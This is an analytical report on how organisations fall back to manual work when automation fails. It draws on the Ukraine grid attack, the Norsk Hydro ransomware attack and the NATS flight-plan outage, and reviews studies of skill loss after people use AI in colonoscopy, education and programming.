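Restarting a plant after a shutdown takes skill. Operators must bring pumps, heaters and valves into service in the right order, and they rarely do this at a plant that runs well.

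### How control-room skill fades

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, study this problem by teaching volunteers to run a simulated plant and testing them again later. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in three studies of 80 people each. Some participants practised the task again, some took a test on it, and some went through the steps symbolically, without operating the plant. Each study used a different type of task, because a refresher that suits a fixed sequence of steps may not suit work where the next step depends on the plant's state.

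Two earlier experiments, with 68 people in each, tested refreshers for a plant start-up. Practising the start-up again helped people keep the skill, as did having to demonstrate it, though demonstrating it raised their mental workload. Symbolic rehearsal and a written test helped people retain knowledge of the procedure. An annual quiz therefore gives a company some reason to think its operators will remember the steps, but less reason to think they can carry them out.

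In these experiments people went weeks without doing the task, while a real operator may go years without a start-up. An emergency is also unlikely to match a rehearsed procedure. Frank and Kluge (2017) asked whether people could use their existing skills to solve a new problem in the simulated plant, and whether general mental ability and memory made a difference. Earlier studies had found that both affect how well people retain a skill.

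Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum (2022) found that even minor refreshers affect how long people retain a complex skill. Retention also depends on how people first learned the skill. Feedback during the original training helped, as did tools that direct learners' attention to the relevant part of the display. People with more experience, motivation and cognitive ability were more likely to keep their competence and to apply it in new situations.

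There is less evidence from working plants. *What should I do now* describes two field experiments in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed emergency skills in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork through short games on the job. Both showed some promise against skill decay. The chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping, according to the same paper. *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, concerns advanced process control, the software layer closest to what an AI system would do in a plant. Researchers are still working out how to measure skill loss in air traffic controllers. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone tried methods on five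 military controllers in a simulator.

The experiments give good reason to expect control-room skills to fade and to think that modest practice helps, but they can't show how well an organisation would cope if it lost its automation.

### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, dispatchers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine saw cursors moving across their screens without their input. Attackers with stolen passwords were opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect lines to the supply, at one substation after another. Sobczak and Behr (2016) recount in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the attackers also changed the passwords, so the dispatchers could not log back in to stop them. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US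 government account based on interviews with company staff.

The attackers then tried to delay the recovery. They wiped workstations and servers, cut the backup power to a control centre and swamped a call centre with thousands of calls. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, describes the most damaging step. The attackers overwrote the software in the devices that passed commands to the substations, so the dispatchers could not have closed the breakers from the control room even with new workstations.

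Field crews went to the substations instead, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers themselves. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, began losing substations at about 3:35 pm and had restored power to every customer by 6:56 pm, a little under three and a half hours later. According to SANS, restoration took three to six hours across all the companies.

The work was manageable because it took only a few dozen visits. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations and consider that figure low, and Kyivoblenergo's own notice listed 30. Once a crew had closed a breaker, electricity flowed without further attention. According to the SANS analysis, many SCADA systems have gone down for a time without any customer losing power, because a grid keeps delivering electricity until something changes its state.

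But two months later the companies were still running under what CISA calls "constrained operations", and Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. Without SCADA, control-room operators can't see a fault as it develops or switch supplies around it remotely, so the crews had restored power without the margin of safety that the automation provided.

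A year later part of Kyiv lost power, and the grid operator Ukrenergo again switched to manual control. Security Affairs' *A new Ukraine power outage may have been caused by hackers* quotes an official saying engineers began restoring supply after 30 minutes and finished in an hour and a quarter.

The response to the 2015 attack is hard to judge because nobody had defined a tolerable interruption beforehand, and the outcome was partly due to mild weather. Sobczak and Behr note that temperatures across much of Ukraine reached the fifties Fahrenheit that day, in a month when Kyiv averages 28. Hospitals also had generators, and customers were used to power cuts. Six hours without electricity in a severe frost might have done serious harm, and equally skilled crews would then have failed the test.

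SANS praises the Ukrainian staff but warns that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Such a utility might have fewer crews, crews who have rarely switched a substation manually, or equipment with no local controls. Hiring and training can fix the first two problems, but the third requires new equipment.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On March 19, 2019, Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, discovered that ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, had spread through its computers. Meyer (2019) reported that morning in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* that the company had switched to manual operations "as far as possible".

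By March 27, four of Norsk Hydro's five business areas were producing at normal capacity, though with manual workarounds, according to the company's *Update on cyber attack March 27* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the Norwegian smelters ran partly by hand to keep the infection from reaching them. A smelter cannot simply stop, because the molten metal would solidify in its cells.

The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, did much worse. It pushes heated aluminium through shaped openings to make parts for cars, buildings and other products.

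| Date in 2019 | Output as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| March 21–22 | Extruded Solutions: 50% |
| March 26 | Extruded Solutions: 60% expected |
| March 27 | Building Systems, one of its four units: about 20% |
| March 28 | Building Systems: 40–50%; the other three units: 80–85% |
| April 23 | Extruded Solutions: about 85% |

The March 26 figure comes from HARBOR Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019), the March 27 and 28 figures from Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*, and the last figure from Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019). Building Systems was completely stopped until March 26. Five weeks after the attack, the head of Extruded Solutions still credited the output to "workarounds and creative solutions".

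The attackers had damaged information rather than machinery. The business areas probably fared differently because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes thousands of different shapes to order. A crew may know how to run the press but not which shape to make next, how many, or for whom. In that case, a drill that tested only whether the crew could run the press would have missed the problem, and a printed list of the week's orders might have helped more than a training course.

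Norsk Hydro's rise from 50% to 85% is hard to read as a measure of fallback, because it reflects both people getting better at manual work and engineers restoring computers during the same weeks. The figures also come from the company, which wanted to reassure its customers, though it did acknowledge that the workarounds were "work-intensive" and that its staff had worked around the clock. Its plants kept the workarounds going for weeks, so they met the test's requirement that people sustain the service.

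### NATS, August 2023

Every airliner that crosses British airspace needs a flight plan giving its route, speed and height. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, sends the plans to NATS, where a program picks out the British part of each route and passes it to the system that supplies controllers' displays. Controllers separate aircraft using radar and radio, but they rely on the plans to know which aircraft are coming and where each is going.

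At 8:32 am on August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It identified the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace by the code DVL. That code stands for Deauville in France, but also for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was on the airline's original plan, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The program stopped, as its designers intended, so that no false data would reach a controller. A backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and stopped too. This all took less than 20 seconds.

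People then had to type flight plans in by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), they could manage about 60 an hour, whereas the program handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak times.

- Against the peak rate, people retained 60 ÷ 900, or 6.7%.
- Against a typical busy hour, they retained between 60 ÷ 800 and 60 ÷ 700, or 7.5% to 8.6%.
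- The Independent compares the same 60 with an all-day average of about 400, which gives 15%.

The busy-hour figure is the fairest for a holiday morning in August.

The staff still knew how to enter flight plans by hand, but NATS had only seven terminals for this at Swanwick, its centre in southern England. Each handled roughly one plan every seven minutes, for a total of about 60 an hour. The terminals and the people trained to use them were there to correct the few plans that the program normally rejected. Matching the program's 800 plans an hour would have taken about 93 terminals at the same speed. Even if training had doubled everyone's speed, they would have entered only 120 plans an hour, or 15% of the program's rate.

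Lack of skill did limit NATS at its other centre, Prestwick in Scotland. Prestwick had terminals too, but its staff used them only for minor edits and had never learned to enter a complete flight plan.

### Four hours that were really two

NATS always stores the next four hours of processed flight plans, so it had some time before the failure affected flights. But the stored plans were useful for less than four hours, because aircraft change speed, route and height, and with the program down, staff had to type in each change. NATS estimates that after about two hours, changes come in faster than people can enter them. It found that some of its own staff had expected the stored plans to delay restrictions for much longer.

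NATS therefore began limiting flights at 11:00, well before the store ran out.

| From | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360, about 75% of expected demand |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

The later cuts came because staff had to spend more and more time on aircraft already in the air and approaching Britain. The same people at the same terminals could support fewer flights at one o'clock than at half past twelve. A tester who assumed their first-hour output would last would have badly overestimated their capacity.

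Engineers restored the program at 14:27, after almost six hours, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03. According to NATS's preliminary report (2023), the program then processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. Processing those plans by hand would have taken more than 26 hours, even at 400 plans an hour.

Over the whole day, 5,592 of the 7,536 forecast flights (74%) operated. This figure overstates how well the manual system performed, since it includes the hours before and after the restrictions. Staff also found 365 flights that they could safely exempt from the limits. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, many of them for days. The investigators found no safety incident caused by the failure.

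Whether NATS passed depends on how one defines the function. Controllers never lost the ability to keep aircraft apart, and NATS kept that job within their capacity by holding other aircraft on the ground. But people working by hand fell far short of letting the public fly more or less as planned. NATS could protect safety only because it could limit the number of flights, whereas a benefits office cannot limit how many people need money.

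### Could NATS have kept enough people?

NATS estimated that handling 80% of the program's work by hand would require about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It also argued that so much typing would lead to more errors and therefore more danger. These estimates come from the company that would have had to hire the staff, but the independent panel behind the Civil Aviation Authority review accepted that full manual cover was not justified on either safety or cost grounds. The panel asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more of the airspace open.

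Until 2004, NATS staff did most of this processing by hand. A job can thus become too big for people to do by hand, without anyone losing a skill, if an employer keeps only enough staff to handle the exceptions while the machine's workload grows.

At NATS, it was the engineers repairing the program who lacked knowledge. The on-site team could not restart it, and a specialist on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the building. The team did not contact NATS's own design expert for more than three hours, or the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four. Frequentis Comsoft then found the fix within about half an hour. The faulty plan was in a queue in a neighbouring system, which sent it again at every restart. NATS's engineers knew each system well but not how the two interacted, and they had wrongly ruled out a single bad plan as the cause.

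Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that nobody could reasonably have expected NATS's engineers to find the fault alone. If so, the length of the withdrawal depended on people outside NATS. NATS had trained its staff in the fallback procedures but had not practised with everyone a failure would affect. The Jersey Evening Post quotes the inquiry's interim finding that there seemed to have been no "multi-agency rehearsal" for an incident on this scale.

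### What ran out in each case

| | Ukraine 2015 | Norsk Hydro 2019 | NATS 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lost | Remote control of substations | Computers and servers across the company | Automatic processing of flight plans |
| Notice | None | None | None, but about two useful hours of stored plans |
| Takeover time | 3–6 hours to restore supply | Little interruption in four business areas; up to a week in parts of the fifth | Typing began at once but never approached normal output |
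| Output by hand | Power for all customers, with less control | Near normal in four areas; half in the fifth after two days | 7–9% of a busy hour |
| Time spent working by hand | Months | At least five weeks | Six hours |
| Main limit | Getting crews to equipment they could operate | Labour and probably order records | Terminals and trained staff |

The Ukrainian crews did better than the NATS staff largely because their work was finite. Each breaker needed closing once, so a small workforce could finish the job. Flight plans keep arriving, and the backlog grows whenever they come in faster than people can type them, as it did in the invented benefits office. Most office work that organisations now give to AI, such as deciding claims or answering customers, also keeps arriving.

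### How far this applies to AI

None of these systems was AI in the modern sense. They followed fixed rules, and people could check the results against a plain standard, such as whether a breaker was open or a flight plan was correct. The staff could still do the work by hand, only more slowly. By contrast, an AI system that decides benefit claims may have taken over judgements that its users no longer practise and that nobody has written down. These three cases therefore reveal little about deskilling. They show what can go wrong even when people still know their jobs, which suggests that replacing an AI that has done the work for years would be harder.

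The NATS program also detected that something was wrong and stopped, whereas an AI model may keep giving wrong answers without anyone noticing, as in Shelby's credit-scoring example.

Other features of these cases apply more directly to AI. NATS's backup failed because it ran the same software as the primary, and a second copy of an AI model would likewise share the first one's faults. In Ukraine, workers had to act while attackers were using the control system against them, and CISA advises companies to assume in their planning that their control systems are actively working against safe operation. An organisation that withdraws an AI it no longer trusts faces a similar task, and needs a way to cut off the AI's access before people take over.

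Staffing at NATS may be the closest parallel to the many offices that adopt AI and keep a small team for the cases it cannot handle. If the AI passes 5% of cases to people and the team is just large enough to handle them, the team could take on perhaps 5% of the whole caseload in an outage, or somewhat more if the cases it usually gets are harder than average.

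## How people perform when AI help is taken away

The flight-plan staff at NATS and the field crews in Ukraine still knew how to do their jobs when the automation failed, but people who work with modern AI may not. Researchers have begun to test this by giving people an AI system, taking it away and measuring how well they work without it.

### Three reasons for a poor result

Suppose clerks in a benefits office decide 15 claims a day without the AI, whereas clerks there used to decide 20. The clerks may have lost skill (deskilling) or, if they joined after the AI arrived, never developed it (never-skilling). Or they may know how to decide a claim but put in less effort because working by hand now feels slow.

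| Explanation | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Deskilling | The same people do worse unaided after a period with AI than they did before it |
| Never-skilling | Newcomers who learned with AI do worse unaided than newcomers who learned without it |
| Reduced effort | People skip work they are able to do, or improve as soon as they have a reason to try |

The office needs to know whether the clerks were coasting or had never learned the job. If they were coasting, they might return to 20 claims a day once they understood that claimants were going without money. Otherwise, they would need training first.

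Public discussion tends to merge the three. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) treats evidence about both physicians and software engineers as signs of "deskilling", although the best-known trial with engineers tested how well they learned something new. The article also cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such worries are weak evidence of skill loss, since pilots have both overestimated and underestimated their own flying skills.

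### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI systems can help by analysing the live video and marking possible growths on the screen.

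Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so doctors who had become used to it still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

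The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Their detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for the study to rule out a change, but the results give no sign that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

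Disuse is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker to appear may search less thoroughly when the AI is off. That would be a change in habit or effort, and the doctor could still have the skill, although the paper's title refers to deskilling.

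### What else could have lowered the rate

The three-month periods differed in more than the use of AI. The centres did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months.

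The suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, weakens the workload explanation. The centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors may have replaced screening examinations with diagnostic ones without working any harder.

But the same change could have altered which patients they saw. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 15% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for whether a patient had reached 60, but age differences among those under 60, or among those over it, could still have affected the rate. However, the second group included more men, who have adenomas more often than women, which should have raised the rate.

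Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers differences between the patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no record of withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter inspections would have lowered the detection rate, so withdrawal times would have helped to show whether doctors were looking less carefully or recognising less of what they saw.

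A few doctors also had a large effect on the result. The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall was small enough to be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two-thirds of them examined by the women. People who score unusually high in one period often score closer to average in the next by chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the two centres whose rates started highest and fell most.

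Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accept the result but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When a reliable AI is detecting growths, a doctor may give less attention to scanning each frame and more to exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction matters little for the fallback test, because a doctor who has reallocated attention still finds fewer adenomas when the AI is unavailable.

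In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also repeated the paper's argument that a trial comparing only AI days with non-AI days would show a benefit even if the doctors had done at least as well before the system was introduced. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and afterwards in 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. Zhou thinks the argument is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each earlier trial had been using AI. Still, any organisation that wants to know how AI has affected its staff's unaided work should measure that work before the AI arrives, because it can't get that figure later.

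### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection without AI at a Japanese centre that had installed it in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers followed 53 doctors from 2021 to 2023, matched similar patients from the two sets of rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total of how far results departed from an expected rate. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% continued to improve, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

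Doctors gain experience over three years whether or not they use AI, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a broadly favourable editorial on the study, notes that it was done at one centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI.

Researchers also disagree about whether the adenoma detection rate measures the right thing. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which it considers too few to settle the matter. The team suspects unmeasured differences between the patients,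 since the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and doctors should hardly need AI to see them. If Henry and East are right, a doctor's detection rate could rise or fall without much change in the number of cancers the doctor prevents.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying a real withdrawal of AI help. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of five millimetres or more.

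| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but they did not clearly keep the gain afterward.

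For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so a moderate loss of skill could have gone unnoticed. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group also reached the last phase nearly two years after starting, on average, so ordinary experience might have made up for any loss by then.

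The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the decline may disappear some time after people stop using AI. In that case people would perform worst in the first days of a withdrawal, and averaging their results over several months could hide the decline. A hospital can postpone some colonoscopies until its doctors have readjusted, but many services can't postpone their work.

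*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The evidence of harm to experienced professionals therefore comes from a single before-and-after comparison. Its result has several other possible explanations, and later work has not confirmed it.

### Learners who had AI from the start

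Never-skilling is easier to study, because researchers can decide at random which learners get AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot that would supply answers, others used a tutor, built on the same AI model, that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest had no AI. All the classes then took an exam without AI.

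*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) recounts a study in which pupils had an AI chatbot, an AI tutor, or no AI during practice. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with no AI. On the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor showed no such loss. An earlier version of the study's paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, attributes the chatbot group's lower exam scores to pupils using it as a "crutch" during practice.

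A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools were a great success. Employers can make the same mistake if they judge new staff by work done with AI.

Professionals can also learn less when they have AI help. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers complete a task with a programming library (a set of ready-made functions) that was new to them. Some could use an AI assistant, and the others wrote the code by hand. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. They finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

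That last result matters for supervision as well as fallback, because an engineer who can't find the fault in a piece of code is ill-equipped to check an AI's work or to take over when the AI has gone wrong. However, the trial measured only what people learned in one short task, not the programming skills they already had. An engineer who used the same library every week might well catch up.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could simply reflect who happened to be in each group.

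A trial from August 2026, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gives weak support to the idea that easy access to help slows learning. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help. Requests were cheap for some of these participants and expensive for others. Average performance rose by 1.95 points with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is what one would expect if help displaces practice, but the difference between cheap help and no AI is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

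### Giving up sooner

Few of these studies can separate lack of skill from lack of effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate them by giving people a "skip" button. In three experiments, adults recruited online worked through fraction or reading-comprehension problems. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the same three final problems alone. Participants knew that there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so anyone who skipped a problem had chosen not to try.

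| Final problems | Solved | Answered wrongly | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: after using AI | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Fractions, first experiment: never had AI | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment: after using AI | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Fractions, second experiment: never had AI | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading: after using AI | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Reading: never had AI | 89% | 10% | 1% |

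Problems that people neither solved nor skipped count as wrong answers. In each experiment, about half of the gap between the groups comes from extra skipping. The other half comes from extra wrong answers, perhaps because the AI group missed the practice that the others got from solving problems themselves, or because they tried less hard.

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before providing the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

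Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up. Once an AI has answered a problem in seconds, several minutes of work on the next one feels excessive. People who rarely work without AI also don't find out what they can do, so they may stop at a problem they could have solved.

An emergency might remove much of this effect. Participants received the same few dollars whether they solved the final problems or skipped them all, whereas a nurse or a control-room operator has strong reasons to keep trying. The loss of persistence might also be brief, since the researchers didn't test anyone again an hour or a day later. The effect could matter more in long, dull fallback work, where a clerk processing a month of claims by hand may start to approve the difficult ones unread.

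### When the gains last

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-service agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers. During software outages, agents who had been using the assistant still performed better than they had before they got it. Tsipursky describes this result as a sign that inexperienced employees had retained what they learned with the AI's help.

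This is one of the few tests of real workers who actually lost AI help. The outages were not timed to suit the agents, who were doing their normal work for customers. But it is limited evidence about fallback. Outages are short, so agents did not have to sustain their performance for weeks. The agents had also been handling conversations themselves all along, which is quite different from taking back a job that the AI had been doing alone.

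The most careful evidence that studying with AI can help people learn comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, July 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave some students access to AI during a learning session and forbade it to others, then tested everyone without it. The students who had used AI scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to roughly the 61st percentile. They still had a smaller advantage a week later.

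Some students broke the rules of the first test, and those who had been allowed AI did so more often. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the estimated benefit to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on whether the researchers identified them from students' admissions, supervisors' reports or both. The benefit is therefore probably real but may be smaller than the headline figure.

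*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, also describes one that found no clear effect on learning. In that trial of 117 people, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained about as much knowledge as those who didn't (Fan et al., 2025).

### Which tools and tasks do harm

How well people perform without AI seems to depend a great deal on what they had asked it to do. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Participants who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern in the engineers' screen recordings, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the engineers who delegated to the AI had the lowest scores. Among Contractor and Reyes's students, those who had the AI explain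 concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

In all three cases, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able, and might have done better with any tool. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers, not the pupils, decided who got the chatbot and who got the tutor. Only the chatbot did harm, though the two used nearly the same technology.

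The nature of the task could explain the call-centre result. Customers often have the same problems, so an agent who sees a good reply can reuse it later without the AI. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem, by contrast, learns nothing that helps with the next one. The agents also read each customer's message and decided what to send, so they practised the job even while the AI was helping.

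Starting skill matters too. A new agent has little skill to lose and can learn a lot from suggested replies. An expert may already know most of what the AI could teach, and mainly risks losing the habit of looking. This would fit the colonoscopy results, where the only sign of harm comes from veterans. But the Japanese and Norwegian veterans showed no such loss, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

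Researchers also choose different comparisons. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents with their own earlier performance, while Bastani and colleagues compared pupils with how they would have performed without AI. A worker who improved with AI, but less than they would have through ordinary practice, could pass the first comparison and fail the second. Neither comparison decides the fallback test, which depends on whether people can provide a minimum level of service. An agent who has learned less than they might have can still meet that minimum.

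Nearly all the tools in these studies assisted a person who still did the job. People have much less opportunity to learn when a function is fully delegated. A clerk who completes decisions that the benefits AI has drafted, with its reasons, may learn something from each case, as the call-centre agents did. If the AI instead decides 10,000 claims a day and the clerk sees only the few that claimants appeal, the clerk has hardly anything to learn from and little chance to practise. None of the studies followed people whose work an AI had taken over completely, and the longest, the Norwegian trial, ran for just over three and a half years.

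## When lost competence can be rebuilt

A failed fallback test matters less when people can easily regain the skills they have lost. An office that fails because its clerks are out of practice may need only a few weeks to retrain them. If it could never retrain them, it would have to keep using the AI however badly the AI behaved.

### Relearning an old skill

People who lose a skill through disuse usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it. In the flight-control experiment at Delft, people who had taken six months off regained pitch control roughly three times as fast as they had first learned it.

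A difference of that size could reverse the result of a test. The hypothetical benefits office was 30 clerks short, needed six weeks to train recruits and could tolerate only three weeks below minimum service. Suppose it can call back 30 former clerks who moved to other departments when it adopted the AI. If they relearn the work three times as fast as recruits learn it, they are ready in two weeks and the office passes. Thirty colleagues who have only checked the AI's decisions might do as badly as the former clerks on the first day, but they would need closer to six weeks to be ready.

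The Delft ratio comes from a joystick task and a break of a few months, so it is only a rough guide to office work after a break of several years. Benefit rules also change, so a clerk who returns after five years has to learn the new rules at a beginner's pace, even if the old habits come back quickly.

### Accountants without their software

For more than a decade, a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees used specialised software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which lose value over the years. In 2015 management switched to a more general accounting system that did not automate this work, so the accountants had to calculate the depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet.

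Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed 16 people at the company and at the old software's supplier. The accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complicated procedures, and those who did the work thought mistakes were likely. The researchers distinguish between knowing what something is and knowing how to do it. For example, an accountant may remember what it means to write off an asset but no longer be able to do it.

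*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the same case, concludes that the company as a whole could no longer carry out this process without the software. As the accountants relied on it more, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its results less carefully. Each of these changes made them rely on the software even more.

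The accountants and their managers didn't have to notice that the accountants' skills had eroded while the software worked. The loss came to light only because management dropped the software. *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (Athow, 2025) quotes Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, describing the system as "too perfect".

The evidence in this case is mostly what people remembered, and the accountants who did this work strongly disliked the change. Nobody had measured their skill before the software arrived. They also had to learn a new system and do more work, which would have made the transition hard even if they had forgotten nothing. The claim in Athow's introduction that the staff could no longer do "core accounting tasks" goes further than the study, in which the loss concerned one process.

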